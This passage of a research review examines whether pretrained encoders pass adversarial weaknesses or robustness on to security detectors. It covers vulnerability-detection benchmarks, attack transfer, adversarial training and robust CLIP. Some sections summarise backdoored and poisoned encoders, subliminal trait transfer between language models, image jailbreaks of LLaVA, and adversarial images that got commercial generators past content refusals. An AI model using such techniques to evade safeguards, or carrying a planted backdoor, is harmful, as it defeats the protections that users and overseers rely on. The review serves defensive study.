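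Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because PrimeVul's test set has a lower share of vulnerable functions than BigVul's, only 2.7%, and F1 tends to fall as vulnerable functions become rarer. Fixing the false-alarm rate gives a better comparison. With at most 0.5% of safe functions flagged, StarCoder2 was a poor detector on both datasets, which was not apparent from its F1 score on BigVul. It missed 69% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul and 90% in PrimeVul. On PrimeVul's test set, that means it caught about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions while raising up to 126 false alarms.

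PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, which are usually almost identical. StarCoder2 labelled both versions correctly in 2.3% of pairs and labelled both safe in 88.3%. Coin flips would label both correctly in 25% of pairs. The model had apparently learned what kind of code tends to contain flaws, but not how to recognise the flaws themselves.

These pairs also make it easy to misread high PrimeVul scores. A detector that flags every function has an F1 of 66.7% on the pairs, because half of the functions are vulnerable, but only 5.2% on the full test set. An F1 of 60% would be worse than flagging every function if it came from the pairs, but a major advance over StarCoder2 if it came from the full set. Before comparing a later result with the 18.05%, a reader has to check which test set it used, whether the researchers rebalanced it, and whether they kept the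 split by date.

PrimeVul tests classifiers that read one function at a time, so its results are weak evidence of what language models can do as agents. An agent can read the rest of the program, run it and check whether a suspected flaw causes a failure. Ding and colleagues concluded in 2024 that useful detection with code language models was a long way off. That conclusion is now out of date, because language-model agents find real flaws in large numbers.

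In an early example, *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (November 2024) reported that an agent from Google's Big Sleep team had found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. A low classifier score on PrimeVul therefore does not indicate what current agents can do.

### Malware files as images

Some researchers classify malware by turning each file into an image, with each byte setting the brightness of one pixel. The usual task is to identify the malware's family, a group of programs that share much of their code.

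Members of a malware family can be nearly identical, so their pictures often look alike. A random split then puts close copies in both the training and test data, as happened with functions in BigVul. High accuracy on such a test shows that the network can match a file to a near-copy, but not that the features will work on next year's malware, whose authors may have rewritten or compressed the code. Ceschin and colleagues list such change over time among the main problems in applying machine learning to security.

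To test whether the gains last, researchers would need to train on files first seen before a certain date and test on later ones. They would also need to train the same network from random weights, because a high score from a pretrained network doesn't by itself show that pretraining on photographs helped. Photographs and program files have little in common, and pretraining on object recognition slightly harmed SRNet even in image steganalysis.

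### What a sound transfer test needs

Most of the necessary checks are cheap, and several come before any training of the main detector:

- Train a tiny classifier on each identifier alone, such as the server address or the name of the recording. If it scores well, divide the data differently. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing the division under which these classifiers do no better than guessing. This isn't always possible, because labels sometimes come from an identifier, as CESNET-QUIC22's did from server names. The detector must then at least not receive that identifier.
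- Remove duplicates, including those that differ only in formatting, and keep the test data out of the pretraining data. ET-BERT's developers used ISCX-VPN for both pretraining and testing.
- Test on data that is newer than the training data and, if possible, comes from a different network or source.
- Give a simple method, such as decision trees, the same visible information as the encoder.
- Report the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate that users could tolerate, and keep attacks about as rare in the test as they are in practice.

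Testing the pretrained features themselves requires comparing three versions of the same network, all using the same labelled data: one frozen, one fine-tuned and one trained from random weights. If the frozen version does well on a clean test, the features are useful as they are. If it does badly but the fine-tuned version beats the one trained from random weights, pretraining has provided a good starting point, as it did for some networks in steganalysis. If the fine-tuned and random versions score the same, their performance comes from the labelled data.

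A frozen encoder can also score low because the classifier on top of it is poor, as with the weaker of the two probes on PE. Trying more than one simple classifier helps rule this out before concluding that the encoder has learned nothing useful.

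## The case that pretraining passes on weaknesses

A detector can pass every test of whether its pretrained features transfer well and still fail against an attacker who alters inputs to fool it. If the detector uses a public encoder, the attacker can study the encoder in advance, and any weakness they find may affect every other system built on it. The encoder probably has many such weaknesses unless its developer trained it to resist small input changes, because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

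### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace many adversarial examples to what they call non-robust features. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if *y·f(x)* is positive on average, meaning *f* tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs.

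To test whether the feature is also robust, they find the permitted change *δ* that makes *y·f(x + δ)* as low as possible for each image, then average these worst-case results. Ear shape might average 0.8 normally and 0.5 in the worst case, so it is robust. A faint texture in the fur might average 0.6 normally and −0.4 in the worst case. The texture is useful but non-robust, because an attacker can make it point to the wrong animal without visibly changing the picture. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy.

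Their main experiment tests whether such patterns are real. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that wrong class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it did well on ordinary test images with correct labels. The visible animals couldn't have taught it this, because they had almost no connection with the labels, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns also found in ordinary pictures of cats.

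An attack made on one network can fool another because networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same useful patterns, including the ones that are easy to reverse.

Some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues accept that they exist. A detector that copies an encoder's weights copies both its bugs and its non-robust features, while a separately trained encoder should share only the non-robust features.

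### Why one altered image can mislead several systems

Suppose an encoder gives an image the features (2, 1), and a small change to the image moves them to (−1, −1). Three teams have each built a linear probe on this encoder for a different task. Each probe's constant *b* is 0, and a positive score means "yes".

| Probe's weights | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | −1.5 |
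| (0.8, 1) | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| (2, −3) | 1 | 1 |

The first two answers flip, although the attacker didn't need to know anything about either probe. The third doesn't change, because the features moved by (−3, −2) and the two effects cancel for this probe: 2 × (−3) + (−3) × (−2) = 0. Systems that share an encoder are therefore likely to fail together, but some tasks may be unaffected.

An attack is stronger if the attacker can choose which features the altered image produces. If those features exactly match another image's features, every probe must give the two images the same score, because a probe receives only the features.

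### What survives fine-tuning

The example assumes a frozen encoder, but fine-tuning changes the weights and might remove the weakness. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* with three versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They trained the first from scratch on the target task, gave the second a new classifier on top of frozen ImageNet features, and fully fine-tuned the third from its ImageNet weights. They attacked each version with full access to its weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under attack.

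| Task | From scratch | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 60.6 → 40.2 | 86.5 → 3.4 | 89.8 → 15.7 |
| Car models | 74.5 → 53.6 | 41.9 → 0.1 | 81.3 → 18.6 |
| Food | 74.5 → 28.2 | 58.6 → 0.7 | 78.9 → 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 95.4 → 57.3 | 78.5 → 0.0 | 95.5 → 1.3 |
| Letters with added noise | 100 → 99.9 | 59.6 → 0.0 | 99.9 → 2.9 |

The last two rows are the most troubling. On these tasks, pretraining barely improved accuracy and removed nearly all of the network's resistance to the attack. Full fine-tuning did slightly better than frozen features but still fell far short of training from scratch.

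When the researchers varied the type and strength of the attack, the pretrained network still did worse in 26 of 28 further comparisons. The exceptions were one attack on food photographs and another on flowers.

A fine-tuned network's weakness might have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. To check, the researchers used the original ImageNet network to build a single pattern that misled it on most images the pattern was added to. The same pattern clearly reduced the accuracy of networks fine-tuned from the original, but hardly affected networks trained from scratch. This is good evidence that the weakness came from the pretrained weights.

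The damage was generally greater when the new task looked less like ImageNet. This suggests that security uses such as classifying malware files as images could be hit harder, although none of the seven tasks came from security. Larger networks did somewhat better. On average, an attack destroyed 81% of ResNet-18's accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 69% for a network about 11 times its size.

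In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong attacked fine-tuned networks using only the public pretrained version, without using the new task, its data or the fine-tuned weights. For each pretrained network, they made one fixed pattern that changed each pixel value by at most about 13 of its 255 steps, and added it to every test image.

Across ten tasks, the average error rate after the attack was 72% for ResNet-101, 78% for ResNet-50 and 95% for a vision transformer. These figures include images the networks would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate the attack's effect somewhat. Some individual results were also far from these averages. On photographs of house numbers, the error rate was about 95% for ResNet-50 but only 11% for ResNet-101, so the attack on the larger network largely failed.

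Patterns that disturbed the earliest layers remained the most effective after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes those layers least because they respond to edges and textures, which almost any visual task needs.

### Several tasks at once

Later studies attacked modern encoders and measured the harm to different kinds of tasks. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, altered images to move an encoder's features as far as possible from their original values, typically changing a pixel value by only about 2.5 steps out of 255. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, also disrupted attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of an image influences the others.

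The table gives results for the smallest version of DINOv2. Segmentation labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, and is scored by how well the labelled regions overlap with the correct ones. Retrieval finds other pictures of the same building. Depth estimation judges how far away each point is, and is scored by its error, so a higher number is worse.

| Task | Study | Before attack | After attack |
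|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Pulfer and colleagues | 96.3% | 0.1% |
| Segmentation overlap | Pulfer and colleagues | 81.4% | 11.6% |
| Retrieval precision, easy queries | Pulfer and colleagues | 82.1% | 0.6% |
| Segmentation overlap, second dataset | Silva and colleagues | 42.0% | 0.8% |
| Depth error | Silva and colleagues | 0.49 | 1.46 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that one attack can harm several tasks, because they come from the same attack on the same set of photographs. For comparison, an attack designed only to disrupt segmentation left classification accuracy at 40.6%. The retrieval and depth tests used other images, so nobody has shown that a single image can cause failures on every task in the table.

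The harm also extends to systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the image encoder in PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 76.9% to 41.6%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, though guessing alone would often be right on those.

Silva and colleagues found that disrupting attention did more harm to depth estimation, segmentation and captioning, which depend on where things are in the picture, while moving the final features did more harm to classification and retrieval. As with the three probes, the harm depends on whether the attack disturbs the part of the representation that a task relies on.

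An encoder's tolerance of everyday image damage is weak evidence that it will resist attack. DINOv2's classification accuracy was still 95.8% after JPEG compression at half quality and 94.5% after heavy blurring. Size also gave little protection. Under attack, the score of the largest DINOv2, which has over a billion weights, fell from 85.2% to 7.4% on easy retrieval queries.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tested the stronger attack, in which the altered image's features match those of an image the attacker chose. They counted a success only when the finished classifier put both images in the same class. They used ten encoders, three image datasets for building the attack and three for the classifiers. In most combinations the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, but the lowest rate was 21%. The attack also worked on image retrieval.

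Most of the encoders were small and trained on CIFAR-10, so the near-perfect success rates may not apply to an encoder such as DINOv3. The attack also worked on one version of CLIP, with success rates between 68% and 100%.

### When attacks fail to carry over

Pulfer and colleagues also have some of the best evidence against the idea that adapted models simply inherit the weaknesses of their pretrained encoders. They built attacks on three public encoders and tested the attacks on versions they had adapted to ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy after the attack, measured on ten easily recognised classes.

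| Encoder | Frozen | Adapted with LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning blocked most of these attacks, but LoRA gave little protection. This is a problem for security engineers, who often choose frozen features or LoRA.

Full fine-tuning is not a dependable defence either, because the attacks by Ban and Dong and by Lei and colleagues both survived it. Lei and colleagues' attack still had a success rate of between 71% and 100% on fine-tuned encoders, which they attribute to how little the encoder's weights changed during fine-tuning.

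The three results are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much fine-tuning changes the encoder and which layers it changes. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which is large enough to change an encoder's weights substantially, and their attack targeted its final features. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned on a much smaller dataset, while Ban and Dong targeted the first layers, which fine-tuning changes least. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different encoders and different limits on the attack. Testing it properly would require fine-tuning one encoder on increasingly large datasets and repeating both kinds of attack.

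Attacks usually transferred poorly between encoders from different teams. Pulfer and colleagues tested attacks across 18 encoders and found that successful transfer was rare and hard to predict. It was more likely between small and large models from the same family, but even then it often failed.

Silva and colleagues got a similar result with CLIP. In 99% of cases, their altered images stopped the original CLIP encoder from ranking the right caption first. The failure rate was between 2% and 6% on two other image-and-text models and a version of CLIP with a different design.

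Lei and colleagues' small encoders shared more weaknesses, but unevenly. An attack built on one of them, SwAV, succeeded 93% of the time against SimCLR but 4% against VibCreg, although all three had the same network design and learned from the same images. The training method evidently affects which weaknesses an encoder acquires.

These failures suggest that the weaknesses are often specific to one set of weights. If so, copying an encoder is much riskier than using a separately trained encoder of the same general kind. Simple processing may also interfere with an attack. Pulfer and colleagues note that their altered images don't withstand resizing or flipping, so a website that shrinks every upload might block the attack unintentionally.

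### From public encoders to commercial models

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, May 2026) complicates that conclusion. The researchers used several public CLIP models together to alter images, which still looked ordinary to people but had CLIP features resembling those of a different picture or phrase. They then showed the images to commercial AI models whose designs they didn't know.

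In one test, they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten famous people to resemble one another, producing 90 images, and asked who was in each. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the attack worked.

| Model | Calls the real event fake | Gives the attacker's chosen name | Fails to name the real person |
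|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (two versions) | 100.0 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 95.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 35.6 | 95.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 48.9 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |

The middle column is the most convincing evidence, because a model may fail to recognise someone even in an unaltered photograph but would rarely pick the attacker's chosen name by chance. The historical test used only eight images, so its exact percentages are less certain.

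The same technique got past content rules. Three commercial image generators had refused to make cartoon versions of ten sexually explicit photographs. After Zhang and colleagues altered the photographs to resemble toys, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, and the cartoons were still explicit.

The models applied their rules, but to the wrong picture. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore doesn't solve the problem, and someone could exploit the same kind of mistake to get a deepfake past a detector.

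The attack was weakest on images containing prominent text. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested, probably because the models could still read the text. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but asking what the article said made the model return to the right answer. Pictures of medicine boxes needed four times the usual limit. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by naming an object that wasn't in the picture, and attentive viewers may notice the alterations in high-resolution images.

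These results are strong evidence that attacks transfer between models, but weaker evidence that models inherit weaknesses from pretraining, because most of the companies don't say which image encoder their model uses. Some encoders may descend from a public CLIP model, or they may have learned the same non-robust features independently, as Ilyas and colleagues' theory predicts. An attack that fools several CLIP models together probably exploits features that many encoders share more than the bugs of a single one. That may be why this attack transferred better than those built on one encoder.

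Language models also share weaknesses when they represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models and found that jailbreaks carried over more predictably between models that agreed on which harmless prompts resemble each other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks, so choosing a model that represents text differently does not guarantee safety. This matches Liang and colleagues' finding that feature transfer and attack transfer tend to rise together.

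### Backdoored encoders

An attacker can also plant a weakness deliberately. A backdoored encoder produces normal features for normal inputs, but when an input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in a picture, the encoder produces features the attacker has chosen. Every system built on the encoder may then make the mistake the attacker wanted.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes two ways to plant a backdoor in a pretrained encoder. An attacker can publish an encoder they have tampered with, or put doctored images on the web and wait for someone to train on them. The second method is possible because developers collect far more images than anyone can inspect.

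According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), Carlini and Terzis were the first to show that poisoned data can plant a backdoor during contrastive learning, the method used to train CLIP. A later attack, BadEncoder, directly changed the weights of a pretrained encoder. More recent work has made the triggers harder to notice and extended the attacks to encoders for both images and text.

A backdoor is harder to find by testing than an ordinary adversarial weakness. An engineer can attack their own detector and measure how often it fails, but a backdoor causes failures only when the input contains its trigger, which the engineer doesn't know. A detector built on a backdoored encoder could therefore do well on clean data and even on standard adversarial tests.

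A defender may not need to know the trigger to detect a backdoor. *BackdoorIDS* proposes a check that requires only the suspect encoder and the input being checked. It looks for groups among the features for that input and treats more than one group as a sign of a backdoor.

### Traits hidden in training data

One model can influence another through data as well as through copied weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though they seem unrelated to the trait. The effect depends on the two models having the same base model.

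*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how subliminal learning works and when it fails. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without mentioning cats. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" much more often than it did before.

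The data contains no mentions of cats, so screening for them wouldn't help. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, the simplest adjustment to its weights apparently also gives it the same preference.

Nief and colleagues found that this adjustment depends heavily on the size of the LoRA addition. They trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, to prefer wolves. Before training, it named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterward, it named them in 1.0% of answers with a LoRA rank of 2, 50.4% with a rank of 32 and 10.3% with a rank of 512. In their tests with different animals, full fine-tuning removed the effect entirely.

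The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, leaving out the system prompt used in the student's training reduced the wolf answers from 50.4% to 12.9%. Most of the effect came from the word "Qwen" in that prompt. When the researchers switched off the LoRA addition for that word alone, the preference largely disappeared.

Subliminal learning passes on traits unreliably, but its effect can be strong in the right conditions. With a system prompt that named ChatGPT in both training and testing, the student chose wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. Among other open models, the effect appeared in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

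The title's claim that the effect comes from LoRA may not hold for every model. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and models from the GPT-4.1 family through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service fine-tunes its models, so outside researchers can't tell whether LoRA caused the effect there too.

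## The case that robustness can be pretrained and inherited

A detector that reuses an encoder's weights inherits the encoder's weaknesses, so it should also inherit any resistance to attack that the developer has built in. If so, one well-funded laboratory could do the expensive training once, and every team that reuses the encoder would get some protection.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error after someone has made the worst permitted change to each image. Salman and colleagues set out this goal, which amounts to:

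minimise over *θ*: the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

Here *θ* is the weights, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Suppose a photograph has a loss of 0.1 unaltered and 3.0 after the worst change within *ε*. Ordinary training would barely adjust the weights for this photograph because 0.1 is already low, while adversarial training would adjust them to reduce the 3.0.

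Nobody can compute the exact worst change to an image for a large network, so developers approximate it. They attack each batch of training images with a few gradient steps, update the weights using the altered images and their correct labels, and repeat. Each attack step needs its own gradient calculation. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the compute of ordinary training.

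Small datasets are another obstacle. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* that adversarial training gives less robustness when data is scarce, as it usually is in security. Training a shared encoder adversarially on a large general dataset would avoid both problems if the robustness carries over to the new task.

### Why a linear probe can inherit robustness

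For a linear probe, simple algebra shows how the robustness could carry over. The probe's score is *w·f(x)* + *b*. When an attacker changes the image from *x* to *x* + *δ*, the constant *b* cancels and the score changes by

*w·*(*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*))

The product of two lists of numbers, multiplied and added up in this way, is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The length of a list, written ‖*w*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. So

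|change in score| ≤ ‖*w*‖ × ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)‖

Suppose ‖*w*‖ is 2 and no permitted attack can move the features by more than 0.3. The score can then change by at most 0.6. An image that scores 1.0 will still score at least 0.4, so its label can't change, but an image that scores 0.5 has no such guarantee because its score could fall to −0.1.

The bound can be nearly exact or very loose. In the earlier example of three probes on one encoder, the attack moved the features by (−3, −2), a distance of about 3.6. The probe with weights (1, 0.5) has a length of about 1.12, so the bound allows a change of up to 4.03, and the score changed by 4. For the probe with weights (2, −3), the bound allows a change of up to 13, but the score didn't change.

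For a label to be safe, the score divided by ‖*w*‖ has to exceed the largest possible change in the features. Shrinking the weights doesn't make labels safer by itself, because halving *w* and *b* halves every score along with the bound.

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for any number of classes, along with a related bound on the average loss. Neither result depends on how the encoder was trained.

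### How much a frozen encoder passes on

Shafahi and colleagues first checked where a network's robustness comes from. They took adversarially trained image classifiers, reset the last few layers and retrained them on ordinary images. The networks stayed robust when only the last layers changed, but robustness dropped suddenly as the retraining reached further back. Most of the robustness therefore came from the features, not the final classifier.

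They then froze a robust ImageNet encoder and trained only a new final layer on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using no adversarial examples. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 5/255.

| New task | Encoder | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.5% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 88.3% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.8% | 0.05% |
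| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 68.9% | 15.2% |

The robust encoder lowered ordinary accuracy by two to four points and clearly passed on some protection, but the attack still fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on more than three-quarters of images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself did much better, with about 53% accuracy under attack. With only a few training images per class, however, the frozen robust encoder gave the best balance of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is encouraging for security tasks.

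One of their side experiments shows how easily a test can overstate robustness. They replaced the linear classifier on the ordinary encoder with a deeper one, and accuracy under the same attack rose from zero to 6.6%. A different attack brought it back to zero. The deeper classifier had probably just made the gradients too small for the first attack to use. The robust encoder's protection held under both attacks.

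Inherited robustness also depends on the images in the new task. Nern and colleagues measured how far an attack could move the features of a robust ImageNet encoder. The features moved by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet itself and 2.75 on Intel Image, a collection of scenes. A linear probe's accuracy on Intel Image fell only from 91% to 85% under attack. On CIFAR-10, the features moved by 15.7 and accuracy fell from 92% to 16%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothes, they moved by 53.2 and accuracy fell from 87% to zero.

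An encoder that is robust on photographs can be fragile on other inputs, so it may give no protection to a malware classifier that turns files into images. A security team can check for this early by measuring how far the features move when inputs are perturbed, which requires no labels.

The bound was too strict to be very useful as a certificate. On Intel Image, 85% of the images survived the attack, but only 56% met the bound's condition. Every image that met it survived, but that isn't quite a proof, because an attack doesn't necessarily find the largest possible movement of the features.

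### Robust encoders can also be more accurate

Salman and colleagues asked whether robust ImageNet encoders give better accuracy on *unaltered* images in a new task, which is a different benefit from inherited robustness but easy to confuse with it. An improvement would be surprising, since adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ImageNet itself. One of their network designs scored 73.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.8% after adversarial training. Yet when they transferred both versions to CIFAR-10, the robust one scored 97.3% and the ordinary one 96.1%.

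With frozen features, robust encoders sometimes did much better than ordinary ones. The best robust encoder reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for the best ordinary one, and 44.2% on aircraft models, compared with 38.5%. On pets, flowers and textures, the two were practically equal. After full fine-tuning, the robust encoders' lead shrank to at most about three points, and on some tasks it disappeared.

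These figures measure the new classifiers' accuracy, not their resistance to attack. It is still unclear why robust features transfer better. One hypothesis is that adversarial training discourages non-robust features, which people can't see, and leaves the encoder with features closer to the ones people use.

The best value of *ε* varied widely between tasks. Encoders trained to resist fairly large changes worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the best *ε* for most other tasks was about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspect that tasks with finer distinctions need a smaller *ε*. They give the example of two classes that differ only in the brightness of one pixel. If that difference is smaller than *ε*, adversarial training teaches the encoder to ignore it, and a probe can't separate the classes.

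Steganalysis is close to this extreme case. Hiding a message changes pixels by about one grey level, and an encoder trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255 is trained to keep its features steady under changes four times that size. It would probably be hard to fool but also bad at finding hidden messages. Detectors of AI-generated images may have a milder form of the same problem if they rely on faint traces.

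### Robust versions of CLIP

Most of the work on modern encoders concerns CLIP. An early method, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP to give adversarially altered ImageNet images the right class labels. This protects CLIP but lowers its accuracy on other datasets, because the training uses only ImageNet's classes.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoid labels altogether. Their method, FARE, trains the new encoder to give every altered image the features that the original CLIP gave the *unaltered* image. For each image, the loss is

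max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of ‖*f*new(*x* + *δ*) − *f*original(*x*)‖²

This keeps the features steady under attack and close to the original ones, so systems built on CLIP can switch encoders without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's features barely change, its similarity to any caption barely changes. For example, if the original feature vector has length 10 and the new encoder's vector is a distance of 0.5 from it, the similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, changes by at most 0.1. FARE needs about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

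*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead continues training CLIP the way it was pretrained. Its method, AdvFLYP, trains the encoder to match altered versions of a million web images with their captions. Wang, Xie and colleagues went further with ΔCLIP, training the image encoder adversarially from the start on about a billion web images. They began with small images to save compute and enlarged them in stages.

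The table gives the accuracy of ordinary CLIP, then of the robust version, when each encoder classifies images by matching them with class names. The tests differ between rows.

| Robust version | Tested on | Unaltered images | Under attack | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 13 datasets | 73.1% → 67.0% | 0.0% → 20.5% | 4/255 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 datasets | 73.1% → 61.1% | 0.0% → 32.4% | 4/255 |
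| AdvFLYP | 14 datasets | 62.0% → 55.8% | 0.05% → 37.7% | 1/255 |
| ΔCLIP | ImageNet | 76.6% → 74.8% | 0.0% → 60.0% | 4/255 |

FARE and AdvFLYP reduce ordinary accuracy by between 6 and 12 points on average, and by far more on some kinds of images. The stronger FARE encoder's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite photographs, although it improved slightly on a set of everyday objects. AdvFLYP's protection also weakens quickly when perturbations exceed the limit used in training, and its accuracy was only 4.0% at 4/255. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still treats the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as a central problem.

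ΔCLIP seems to have nearly avoided the trade-off, but the comparison favors it because its encoder is larger than that of the ordinary CLIP in the table and its developers used more data and better captions. It also scored only 46.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, while ordinary CLIP scored 77.5%. Even so, its 60% accuracy at 4/255 is far above the 35% that FARE reached on ImageNet, which suggests that building in robustness during pretraining works better than adding it afterwards.

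Schlarmann and colleagues also tested whether a larger system inherits its encoder's robustness. They put FARE into LLaVA, which answers questions about images by passing CLIP's features to a language model, and left the rest unchanged. They tried to make LLaVA output chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with ordinary CLIP and none succeeded with the stronger FARE encoder.

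An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has an easier job. On a standard set of questions about images, FARE raised LLaVA's accuracy under attack from zero to 30.5%, so most attacked questions still got a wrong answer. It also lowered LLaVA's accuracy without an attack from 74.5% to 68.3%.

FARE also weakened jailbreaks delivered through an image. When pixel changes were limited to 16/255, altered images got LLaVA to comply with 24 of 40 harmful requests with ordinary CLIP and 15 with FARE. With an unaltered image, LLaVA complied with 12 and 13 requests, respectively, so the robust encoder removed most of the attack's benefit but didn't reduce the compliance that occurred without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because better attacks may appear.

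Testing defences against weak attacks is a recurring problem in this field. When Xing and colleagues retested a competing defence, TGA-ZSR, it kept 37.9% accuracy under one common attack but 0.07% under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

### Protection without adversarial training

Some encoders resist attacks a little better than others without being trained to. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, ICCV 2025) compared seven encoders trained on unlabelled images with one trained on ImageNet's labels. The most robust, MoCoV3, fell from 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet to an average of 40.5% across many attacks, while the encoder trained on labels fell from 76.1% to 34.5%. MoCoV3 was therefore 1.5 points less accurate on ordinary images but six points more accurate under attack.

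The gain is modest and depends on the task. When the researchers used the frozen encoders to label every pixel in an image, all eight systems lost between 73% and 78% of their performance under attack. The averages also include weak attacks, so 40.5% doesn't mean MoCoV3 would withstand a determined attacker.

A defender can also leave the encoder alone and clean its inputs. The defender adds random noise to the image to mask the attacker's small changes, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise. Carlini and colleagues proposed a version with a guarantee. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and a large enough majority for one label proves that no change below a certain size could alter the result.

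*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tested the cleaning step with DINOv2 against attacks limited to 3/255. When the step added a lot of noise, it protected the encoder against every attack tested. But the diffusion model then has to redraw much of the picture, and sometimes the main object disappears. For the smallest DINOv2, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, and precision in finding pictures of the same building fell from 84.5% to 62.0%.

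With little noise, accuracy on unattacked images didn't fall, but the protection was poor. Accuracy was 46.3% under a basic attack and 2.2% under one that randomly shifts, flips and rescales the image while searching for a change that fools the model. Including the cleaning step in the attacker's gradient calculations weakened the low-noise defence further.

Heavy cleaning is also risky for detectors. It would probably erase a hidden message before the detector could find it, and it would pass every real photograph through an image generator, which could add the traces that a detector of AI-generated images looks for.

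### Robust models as surrogates

Making one model more robust may put others at greater risk. *Defense That Attacks* describes 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The main experiment used both versions of four small designs as surrogates and of eight larger ones as targets. The researchers used each surrogate to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255, then tested the targets on them. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

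| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

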